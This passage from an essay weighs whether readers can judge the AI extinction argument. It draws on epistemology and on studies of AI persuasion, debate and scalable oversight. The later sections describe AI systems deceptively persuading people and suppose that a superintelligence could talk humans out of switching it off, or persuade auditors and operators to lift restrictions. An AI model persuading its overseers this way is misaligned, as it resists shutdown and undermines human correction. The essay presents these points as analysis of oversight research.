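One commenter replied that a wider reference class contains real upheavals. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, in 10 years or 100, and that humanity might go extinct. In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease would kill millions unless the authorities locked down a province. In 1519 an Aztec ruler heard that strangers had landed on the coast in giant boats. The priests had wrongly warned for years that the sun might not rise, so he could have dismissed their talk of a returning god, but the Europeans would still have destroyed his civilisation. The commenter thought the conquest of the Americas was an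 especially good comparison because a small group with better technology overwhelmed a large society.

Briggs answered that he meant only claims that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and that people will experience heaven on earth if they do the right things first and perish if they do not. This class is narrower than all transformative change but does not single out any technology. Another participant thought the European conquest fitted even this description surprisingly well, at least the part about perishing. Examples of heaven on earth were much harder to find.

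Neither side calculated a base rate. The commenter chose cases in which the warning came true and did not count the feared plagues and superweapons that never arrived. Even the 1942 physicist's warning came only partly true, since atomic weapons arrived but have not destroyed humanity. The same commenter noticed a different problem with Briggs's class. Most religions do not predict a messiah, and many of the exceptions descend from Judaism or borrow from Christianity. Hundreds of failed prophecies may therefore repeat one idea, which would make them weaker evidence than hundreds of independent failures.

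Other writers have tried to identify which warnings deserve a better reference class. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, proposes that people who predict the end of the world should show how their prediction differs from earlier ones, and why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists meet this standard. One assessment covered 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten got the amount about right. The student argues that AI researchers fail the standard because they have repeatedly promised too much, as with Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended in 1992 with little to show for it. That evidence is out of date, because AI has since advanced faster than many forecasts predicted. It also concerns abilities that arrived late rather than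 dangers that never appeared. The proposal is still useful, because it specifies what should change a base-rate sceptic's mind.

In *Memetic Judo #1*, an activist who collected replies to common dismissals of AI risk points out that humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone alive to check the record will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, however dangerous the past was. In the same post, Will Petillo separates religious prophecies from warnings that many relevant experts supported. Petillo counts the feared Malthusian crisis of overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people averted or partly averted. The separation is sensible, but Petillo compiled the list from memory, and "averted" is a generous category because a disaster that never happened looks the same whether people prevented it or were wrong to expect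 it.

Briggs later said he would separate two ideas if he wrote the post again. He was still convinced that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. But he thought people from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam might express any large hope or fear in messianic terms, so he did not think his post justified complacency about AI.

### Why the reference class does not settle the matter

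Settling this dispute would give everyone a better prior, but readers still wouldn't know whether to trust the AI extinction argument. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. If Briggs's class contains 100 prophecies, all false, the rule gives the next one a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. If the wider class contains 20 warnings, three of which came true, the rule gives 4/22, or about 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

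A reader who trusts their own judgement and gives the argument a likelihood ratio of 5 would go from 1% to about 5% with the narrow reference class, and from 18% to about 53% with the wide one. A reader with epistemic learned helplessness would stay at 1% or 18%. Persuading this reader to use the wide class could raise their estimate eighteenfold, but they would still not change it in response to the argument itself.

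The stance depends on a track record of arguments that convinced the reader, rather than a track record of events. Most failed doomsday prophecies are irrelevant to it because they never convinced the reader. Someone who has disbelieved a hundred street preachers has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong, but that record doesn't suggest that they are gullible. Conversely, Velikovsky's books were evidence of Alexander's gullibility because they convinced him, even though they were about the past and predicted no apocalypse.

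A forum comment on Briggs's post mentions epistemic learned helplessness, but most of the exchange is about which past claims resemble the claim about AI. People who take the stance might find both sides of that exchange convincing. They would then have less reason to trust their prior than they thought, but they would be no better at judging the AI extinction argument.

### The debate over modest epistemology

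Lewis published his defence of modesty in late 2017, around the time Yudkowsky attacked the idea in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when people can expect to do better than experts and institutions.

Lewis begins with two equally good judges of trees. Adam is 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows the two are equally reliable, should split the difference and say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, because he has no more reason than Oliver to think Beatrice is the one making the mistake. If Adam gave his own reasons extra weight, he would count them twice, since his 80% already includes them. The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent and equally large, the average of 100 guesses has an error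 about ten times smaller than a typical single guess.

People often object that experts are biased. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. According to a review in The Philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne similarly argues that people may tend to see bias in others because they fail to notice their own.

Yudkowsky agrees that outsiders should sometimes defer. He would not try to predict the price of a large company's shares, because thousands of well-equipped traders can make money by correcting any error. He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from economics blogs that it was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus for a healthier economy, and nobody else could profit by correcting the policy, so an obvious mistake could persist.

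Yudkowsky objects to modesty mainly because it ignores evidence. Cranks also believe that they reason well, so a modest person is supposed to consider how reliable people with that belief are on average, even though people know more about themselves than that. He compares a person who is awake with dreamers who wrongly think they are awake. If people were dreaming a third of the times they believed they were awake, someone who ignored all their other evidence would have to conclude that there was a 33% chance they were asleep right now. He argues that good reasoners should use all their evidence, even if a dreamer or a crank could misuse permission to do the same.

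Yudkowsky also asks why modest people do not believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they may overrule the majority on this, they are using the discretion that modesty was supposed to remove. Lewis moves some way towards the majority by giving theism a probability of 10%. He discounts the number of believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and he notes that better-informed people tend to be atheists. This is reasonable, but deciding whose opinions to discount takes judgement, and Lewis admits that such adjustments leave room for fudging. He has the same difficulty with the question of whether, in the early 1940s, vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A modest person needs some understanding of the subject to work out which group the question belongs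 to.

The Bank of Japan was a poor example of an outsider beating the experts. After the bank began creating much more money in 2013, Yudkowsky cited economic growth of 2.3% as confirmation that he was right. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that Yudkowsky was mistaken and that this undermines a key point of the book. Real growth from 2013 to 2017 averaged only about 1% a year, and inflation stayed low. Scott Sumner, one of the economists Yudkowsky had relied on, still thinks the new policy helped but considers the figure of trillions too high. The episode doesn't affect Yudkowsky's logical objection to modesty, but it supports Lewis's suspicion that people overrate their successes against experts.

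Philosophers also use "modesty" in a slightly different sense. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, calls people immodest if they take their own standards of reasoning to be among the most reliable ones available to them. Many philosophers think that rationality requires immodesty, because a modest person seems to distrust the standards they use. Daoust argues that modesty is permissible in some groups of people with limited abilities who work together, such as juries. Condorcet's jury theorem is relevant here, since it implies that if eleven jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%.

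### What applies to a stance about one field

On ancient history, Alexander relied on his own record of being fooled, which is the kind of specific self-knowledge Yudkowsky wants people to use, so Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted evidence does not apply to him there. It does apply to readers who have never fallen for a false argument about AI, and who set the extinction argument aside only because people in general fall for clever arguments. They are judging themselves by an average when they could try to find out how good they are at judging such arguments.

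Yudkowsky adds that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else. The same test is fair for epistemic learned helplessness, but it has to be applied one field at a time. Alexander clearly did better by ignoring pseudohistorians than he would have by believing each in turn. Nobody can yet make that comparison for arguments about human extinction.

Lewis's argument about Adam and Beatrice gives the stance little support, because it applies only when a second person disagrees. Alexander would have had the same reason to distrust himself if he had been alone on an island with the books of Velikovsky and three of his rivals. Averaging his opinion with those of ten equally gullible readers would not have helped either, because they would all have made the same mistake. Condorcet's theorem also shows that a majority of bad judges can be more likely to be wrong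 than any one of them.

The comparison between a sundial and an atomic clock is more useful, because it supports what Alexander did after setting the arguments aside. Lewis advises people to believe the experts where they agree, and to have little confidence in any answer where they do not. AI experts disagree about extinction, so by Lewis's rule a reader who sets the argument aside should not feel sure that humanity is safe.

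Strong modesty also has a problem when applied to itself. Lewis acknowledges that most epistemologists reject his view, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. He exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. Epistemic learned helplessness would have a similar problem if it covered every subject, since Alexander's essay is itself a clever argument for a surprising conclusion. If it covers only ancient history, the problem disappears, because the essay's argument is not about ancient history.

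Lewis also suggests that people track two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". This distinction helps describe the puzzling reader of the AI extinction argument, who might put extinction at 80% by their own lights but 10% all things considered. Lewis thinks people should usually report the "by my lights" figure, so that others can average independent impressions without counting one borrowed opinion several times. That advice suits modest people, whose impressions each carry a little information. A reader with epistemic learned helplessness thinks their 80% carries none, and would only mislead others by adding it to the average.

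## Can readers tell good arguments from bad ones?

The case for setting aside the AI extinction argument starts from the premise that, in some fields, readers cannot tell true arguments from false ones by how convincing they are. In January 2013, commenters on Scott Alexander's essay disputed this within hours, mostly by describing how they handled strange claims. Since then, researchers have tested the premise almost directly by having people and AI systems argue for true and false answers to the same questions.

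### The objections of 2013

A commenter called celandine13 loved the essay but disagreed with it. She had once held much the same view and, like Alexander, had tended to believe whatever she had read last. She had since come to think that judging ideas for oneself is not that hard. One of her examples was "strong AI", roughly the idea of machines with general intelligence, which had confused her. She read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research. She still didn't fully understand the subject, because she had never properly learned mathematical logic, but she was "sure enough to go on with my life".

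She usually read Wikipedia and one scholarly paper. If she was still uncertain and interested, she read several more papers and asked experts. She checked things that an outsider can judge. For example, a claim that needs five separate assumptions is less likely to be true than a claim that needs one, and a study of 15,000 people is better than a study of 15. She had caught arithmetic mistakes in a popular author's books without being a fitness expert. She also looked through a book of herbal medicine from 1880 and found, after thirty seconds of searching, that most of the treatments were poisonous.

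Another commenter, mindstalk, replied that people with science PhDs could sound just as self-aware and confident while believing that global warming was a hoax. The reply is fair because celandine13 had no independent check on her own judgement. Her best examples were also easy to look up, such as whether a herb is poisonous. Nobody could look up whether strong AI would be dangerous, and whatever her friends told her about AI in 2013 is long out of date.

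Chris Hallquist objected that sound arguments from pure reasoning are very rare. Most arguments depend on facts, so anyone who believes one without investigating is trusting its author to get the facts right and leave out nothing relevant. Hallquist had read creationists and Christian apologists, then the replies, then the replies to the replies, and found that it eventually became clear who was right. When he had no time for the replies, he found it easy to suspend judgement. He suspected that Alexander found this hard, and that other people might not need Alexander's remedy.

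Alexander answered that creationism is an easy case. Evolution has such a high prior that he could admire the sophistry of a good creationist argument without any risk of believing it. Evolution's defenders, some of them experts, also rebut creationist arguments point by point, including some that he could not have rebutted himself without daunting work. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory, although Carl Sagan's critique of Velikovsky was an exception. The sceptics who do reply to cranks often misunderstand them. For example, many tell homeopaths that their remedies contain no atoms of the active ingredient, which homeopaths already know and build into their theory. Alexander found even Christian apologetics hard to judge, because some defences of the Bible seemed to him much stronger than the attacks. He added that the Bible could be mostly accurate as history and Christianity still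 be wrong.

The AI extinction argument has one of the two advantages that made creationism easy to judge. Plenty of competent people have criticised it, so a reader can follow the exchange as Hallquist recommends. But no position on AI has a prior as high as evolution's, so the reader has no safe default belief while the two sides answer each other. Suspending judgement doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who does so still has some probability of extinction in mind and in practice keeps their prior, as Alexander would. Hallquist differs from Alexander mainly in expecting to come back and read the replies.

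A commenter called siodine compared arguments to untested software and advised against trusting one before testing it against reality. Alexander replied that testing is usually the difficult part, because people can disagree about which of several conflicting studies was done well. Cranks have the least success with questions that are very easy to test, such as simple physics. A prediction of human extinction is among the hardest to test, because no one would survive to confirm it.

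The researcher Gwern Branwen questioned Alexander's Bayesian claim. If half of a person's beliefs are false but 90% of the arguments they meet are true, their beliefs would become more accurate if they believed everything they were told, even if the false arguments sounded exactly like the true ones. Another commenter joked that it would be "a neat trick" to acquire so many false beliefs in such a truthful environment. Even so, an argument that a reader cannot judge may still be good evidence if it comes from a source that is usually right.

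### Checks that need no expertise

Another commenter, komponisto, recommended *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, an essay by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. When arguments conflict, Salamon advises, "don't give up or take a vote". She says people should notice that they are confused and look for more information, while guarding against the habit of favouring whatever supports their existing view.

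Salamon's advice is almost the opposite of Alexander's policy for ancient history, where he had already looked for further information and found only more arguments he couldn't judge. Her advice works when the reader can assess the new information. Aaronson doubts that goals and abilities are independent in practice, so a reader torn between him and the extinction argument could ask whether AI systems come closer to their makers' intentions as they become more capable. An outsider would find measurements of that easier to use than another essay on either side.

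An amateur can also ask whether an argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would establish something known to be false. A commenter called dmorr applied this test to the doomsday argument, which estimates how many people will ever live from the number born so far. If a person is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all human births, there is a 95% chance that they are not among the first 5%, in which case the total is at most 20 times the number born so far. But the millionth human could have concluded in the same way that no more than 20 million people would ever live, and more than 100 billion have been born since. The commenter was very suspicious of an argument that would once have been just as convincing and totally wrong. Defenders can answer that a method with 95% reliability has to fail for some people, and that it fails for the earliest ones.

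The last step of the AI extinction argument is the claim that more resources help with almost any goal and that humans who might interfere are an obstacle. Readers can test whether this claim proves too much. Large companies and governments also want resources and dislike interference, but they have not killed everyone, so the claim is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that companies consist of people and are not vastly more capable than the rest of humanity. This reply is reasonable, and it makes the conclusion depend heavily on how large a gap in ability AI will open up. Readers can identify that premise without knowing any computer science, but the test doesn't show them whether it is true.

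### When only one side argues

If people could recognise true arguments, an advocate would succeed more often when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

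In the first experiment, 123 students talked to an AI model, GPT-4.5. On the last question, which the researchers chose because the student felt unsure about it, the AI always took the opposite side. In the fourth experiment, which used questions that participants felt about 90% confident of, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Dividing the success rate for true claims by the rate for false ones gives a rough likelihood ratio for the fact that a person was persuaded:

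| Adviser on the last question | Success when right | Success when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unsure participants | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| AI, confident participants | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human, confident participants | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

Neither of the differences for AI is statistically significant. When Jones and colleagues pooled the trials in which the adviser's record could not reveal the answer, AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when right and 71% when wrong. That difference is significant, but the ratio is only 1.1. So the premise is strictly false even for AI advisers, but close to true.

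The human advisers succeeded less often with false claims partly because they often didn't believe them. Advisers arguing against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when the claim they defended was true and 26% when it was false, a ratio of 2.8. For advisers defending their own first answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a ratio of 1.3. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests that listeners noticed reluctance or incompetence more easily than falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly believe their argument and have practised making it for years, so the ratio of 1.3 is the better guide for their readers.

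True claims had the largest advantage over false ones when the listener already knew something. In the pooled results, the advantage was almost zero among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confident and right, and who became hard to talk out of their answer. Alexander's division between fields he knows and fields he doesn't fits these results well.

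Conspiracy theories are closer to the pseudohistory that fooled him. An AI can talk people out of such theories with facts, as *Just the Facts* reported, but it can also talk people into them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI that argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first of the four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84).

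Participants were more likely to change their minds by a large amount when an argument pointed toward the truth. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far, a ratio of about 2.3. Being strongly persuaded by an argument may therefore be better evidence that it is right than being slightly persuaded.

One participant in a later experiment went through a shorter version of Alexander's experience with Velikovsky. The participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to an AI that supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10% after a second AI rebutted it. In the first experiment, such corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. This supports Hallquist's faith in rebuttals,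 but the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, which would weaken anyone's trust in its arguments, and nobody then argued for the theory a second time.

Costello and colleagues also tried telling the AI to use only accurate claims. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. The arguments for conspiracy theories became less persuasive partly because the AI sometimes stopped arguing for the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. In other conversations, it still persuaded people of false conclusions by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A reader who checks every fact, as celandine13 would, could miss the omitted context.

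Political questions usually have no agreed answer, so studies of political persuasion cannot yield a ratio of this kind, but they do show what people respond to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

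The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem more like a by-product of its persuasiveness than the cause, since telling another model to fabricate evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence they receive and notice little about its quality.

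*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments that supports the same conclusion. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems competed with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. On political issues, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

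The listeners could barely tell how accurate their partners were. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A reader who waits some months before acting on a convincing argument will lose much of its persuasive effect, perhaps including the effect of anything true in it.

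### When both sides argue

Computer scientists study two-sided argument because supervisors will need a way to recognise wrong answers if AI systems surpass them in knowledge. In one proposal, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

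*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result from debates in which the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped them further, which suggests that persuasiveness served truth better than falsehood in these debates. Having an opponent seems to matter because a lone adviser can hide things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds that in an earlier study of human advisers, many of the judges' errors came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

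Later studies tested claims closer to those people ordinarily argue about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge specific claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. An adviser who contradicted the judge's first opinion changed it 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. That ratio of about 1.5 is better than the 1.1 for AI advisers in the pooled trials of Jones and colleagues, but single advisers arguing for a false claim still changed the minds of more than half the people who had started out correct.

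Debate also helps on unfamiliar subjects, but people end up less accurate there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about obscure scientific and technological developments, each under one of five procedures. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The debate group started below chance, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean, and its final accuracy was not much better than chance. However, people were partly aware of when they couldn't tell who had won. Among judgements made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence after reading a debate, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements.

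Style can still change readers' verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing to anchor the reader. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. A commenter on Alexander's essay reported that Thomas Aquinas wrote as flatly as he could so that charm would not make his errors more persuasive. Readers could similarly restate both sides of the AI debate in plain sentences before comparing them.

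Debate may not be the best format for the least able judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement and a judge checked the result. The weakest AI judges were about 6% more accurate with this method than with a debate, while stronger ones were slightly less accurate. If people are similar, a reader who struggles to judge the arguments might learn more from a document written jointly by critics and defenders of the extinction argument than from watching them debate. Experts and sceptics have tried such a project on AI risk.

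### How closely these questions resemble AI extinction

Participants in the persuasion experiments spent little time on each question. Students talked to GPT-4.5 for just over a minute on average, and the political conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone who has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looked for a flaw and found none has done far more work, so their conviction should be better evidence than a participant's change of answer, though no experiment has measured how much better.

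Readers may also be safer with a book than with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a short written message. But readers can't question a book, and asking questions seems to help people notice when something is wrong. In part of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who could question the AI accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Those who saw only a bare statement of the AI's answer accepted it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

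The extinction argument also depends less on large numbers of facts than conspiracy theories or political campaigns do. It rests mainly on a few inferences and comparisons, such as the comparison of AI training to the natural selection that gave humans a taste for sugar. The flood of claims that works so well for AI persuaders is therefore less of a danger with this argument. But fact-checking is also less useful, because a reader can confirm everything Yudkowsky and Soares write about sucralose without learning whether AI training resembles evolution in the way the argument requires.

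The most important difference is feedback. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave either four right answers or four wrong ones, then argued for a false answer to a question that the participant had confidently got right. Among participants who learned the correct answer after every conversation, 67% accepted the false answer from the AI that had been right before, and 21% accepted it from the AI that had been wrong. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. So people can learn whom to distrust, but only if someone tells them which answers were right. Nobody has done this for readers' judgements about human extinction, so those who feel competent to make them have had no chance to find out if they are wrong.

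These experiments suggest a ratio between 1 and 1.5 for an outsider who hears one side, and perhaps around 2 for someone who has followed both sides carefully. Even a ratio of 2 would raise a prior of 10% only to 18%, so readers who ignore the argument altogether are making an error, but a fairly small one. The error would be larger for people with real knowledge of machine learning, if that knowledge helps them as much as it helped the confident participants.

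### When the arguer is an AI

Alexander reserved his distrust for very carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about. A persuasive AI can construct equally careful arguments on any subject for anyone who asks. In one part of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn of the conversation. A second AI predicted which would be most persuasive, and the listener saw only that one. This is like the earlier example of ten advocates, but with the selection repeated every time the AI speaks. In the smaller open models, where the researchers tested the method most fully, it increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

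As persuaders improve, an argument's being convincing becomes weaker evidence that it is true, even for people who used to judge arguments well. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been right four times in a row argued for a false answer to 24 students who were unsure of the question, and convinced 96% of them. Even if it convinced every such student when its answer was true, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04. Experts are harder to persuade, but an AI that could mislead them equally often would put them in the same position as Alexander reading Velikovsky.

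Epistemic learned helplessness would then be the right response to far more arguments than Alexander had in mind. It would apply to reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones, which is a problem for anyone who uses it only against alarming conclusions. An AI might argue that AI will destroy humanity, or that its own design is safe and its operators should remove a restriction. A person who knows that the AI could have made either case equally convincing should not change their mind because of either one.

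Ignoring an AI completely, however, could mean missing a lot of useful information. A better policy is to accept only claims that pass a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the AI is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* develops such a procedure, in which each check has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 20%, a false claim will pass five checks in a row at most about 0.03% of the time. The limit must hold whatever the AI has already said, because its answers can steer the person towards easier questions. The procedure works well for mathematics and computer code, but it is much harder to apply to a forecast about superintelligence, because outsiders can test few of the claims.

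Listeners could also rely on the AI's character, as Branwen's example relies on a truthful environment. When Costello and colleagues instructed four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories, three of them tried to in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% and more often argued against the theory. If a listener knew that an AI would argue only for claims it had good reason to think true, the fact that it argued for a claim would be evidence for that claim. But listeners rarely know this. The students who had dealt with a consistently wrong AI recognised that it was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told it to deceive them.

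Hearing both sides of an argument also offers less protection as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier research compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

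In the last step of the extinction argument, a superintelligence has to deal with humans who might switch it off, and it could do so by talking them out of it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a version of this danger, in which an AI with the wrong goals persuades its auditors. Someone who distrusts convincing arguments because experiments show that AI can talk people into falsehoods has therefore accepted evidence that makes this step more plausible.

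## Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

People often dismiss an argument because they know its conclusion is false, even when they cannot say where the argument goes wrong. A pupil who meets a clever proof that 1 equals 0 does not start to doubt arithmetic. Unlike epistemic learned helplessness, this way of refusing a convincing argument does not require people to distrust their own judgement in the field. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), defends it for controversial questions as well as for trick proofs. If his defence also worked for AI, people could call the AI extinction argument wrong rather than only set it aside.

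### Motion, heaps and 1 = 0

In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, a runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Zeno argued that nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so the runner never arrives. Mathematicians now reply that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to exactly 1, and that at a steady speed the times also add up to a finite total. Zeno's contemporaries had no theory of infinite sums, but they knew his conclusion was false because they had seen people cross rooms.

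The heap paradox is harder to answer. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that 10,000 grains are not a heap either. A similar argument, which removes one hair at a time from a full head, seems to show that nobody is bald. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning fails, but few conclude that there are no heaps or bald people.

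A trick proof that 1 = 0 needs only school algebra:

1. Let x = 1.
2. Multiply both sides by x, which gives x² = x.
3. Subtract 1 from both sides, which gives x² − 1 = x − 1.
4. Factorise the left side, which gives (x + 1)(x − 1) = x − 1.
5. Divide both sides by x − 1, which gives x + 1 = 1.
6. So x = 0. But x = 1, so 1 = 0.

The mistake is dividing by x − 1, which is 0, because dividing by 0 has no meaning. A pupil who doesn't notice this can still be certain there is a mistake somewhere.

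So "if you can't refute it, you must accept it" is a bad rule. But these examples are easy, because almost everybody has overwhelming evidence against each conclusion.

### Moore's reversal

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) used the same kind of refusal against scepticism. A simple form of the sceptic's argument is that you know you have hands only if you know you are not dreaming, and you don't know you are not dreaming, so you don't know you have hands. Moore reasoned that since he did know he had hands, at least one of the sceptic's premises had to be false.

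Moore and the sceptic can agree that the argument is valid, but they still have to decide which claim to give up. Moore thought he should keep the claim he was most certain of, and he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could offer. Fantl notes that Moore didn't much care where Bertrand Russell's argument for scepticism went wrong, but was inclined to reject the premise that inductive reasoning never gives certain knowledge.

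People who use Moore's reversal to reject a valid argument can't keep trusting their impression that every premise is almost certainly true. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so a person's doubts about the premises must add up to at least their doubt about the conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion of a five-premise argument is false must therefore give at least one premise a 19.8% or higher chance of being false, though they don't have to know which one. If they were 95% sure of each premise, their doubts would add up to only 25%, and they would have to give the conclusion at least a 75% chance of being true.

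Philosophers disagree about the limits of this method. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, quotes David Lewis's view that philosophers should not expect to undermine or justify people's existing opinions to any great extent. But Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, rejects Adam Leite's claim that what people believe before they do any philosophy is enough to neutralise scepticism about the external world. Even if Moore was right, he started from the belief that he had hands, and few beliefs about politics, history or technology are as certain as that.

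### The dogmatism puzzle

If knowing that a conclusion is false always entitled people to dismiss arguments for it, they would never have to listen to arguments against anything they know. Saul Kripke turned this worry into a puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. As Rodrigo Borges recounts, Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in print in 1973, and Kripke published his own in 2011. The puzzle goes as follows, using Harman's example of a stolen book.

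1. I know that Tom stole the book.
2. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it points away from the truth.
3. So I know that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should disregard any evidence of Tom's innocence that ever turns up.

Each step of the puzzle looks right, but the conclusion seems absurd. Baumann (2013) shows in *Knowledge And Dogmatism* that a sceptic could use the puzzle to argue that nobody knows anything, because knowledge would entitle people to ignore contrary evidence and nobody is ever entitled to do that. Baumann avoids this result by denying that any amount of knowledge entitles a person to ignore evidence.

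Harman's own answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose I know that Tom stole the book, and then a librarian shows me a recording of somebody else taking it. Before I saw the recording, I knew that any such evidence would be misleading. Now that I have seen it, I no longer know that Tom is the thief, so I no longer know that the recording is misleading and can't dismiss it on those grounds.

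This answer doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy the knowledge. If a forgetful neighbour vaguely recalls seeing Tom elsewhere, I may still know that Tom stole the book, and therefore that the neighbour's evidence is misleading. Yet it seems I should become slightly less confident that he stole it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued that Harman's defenders must either accept some dogmatism or give up the very plausible idea that people may disregard evidence they know to be misleading.

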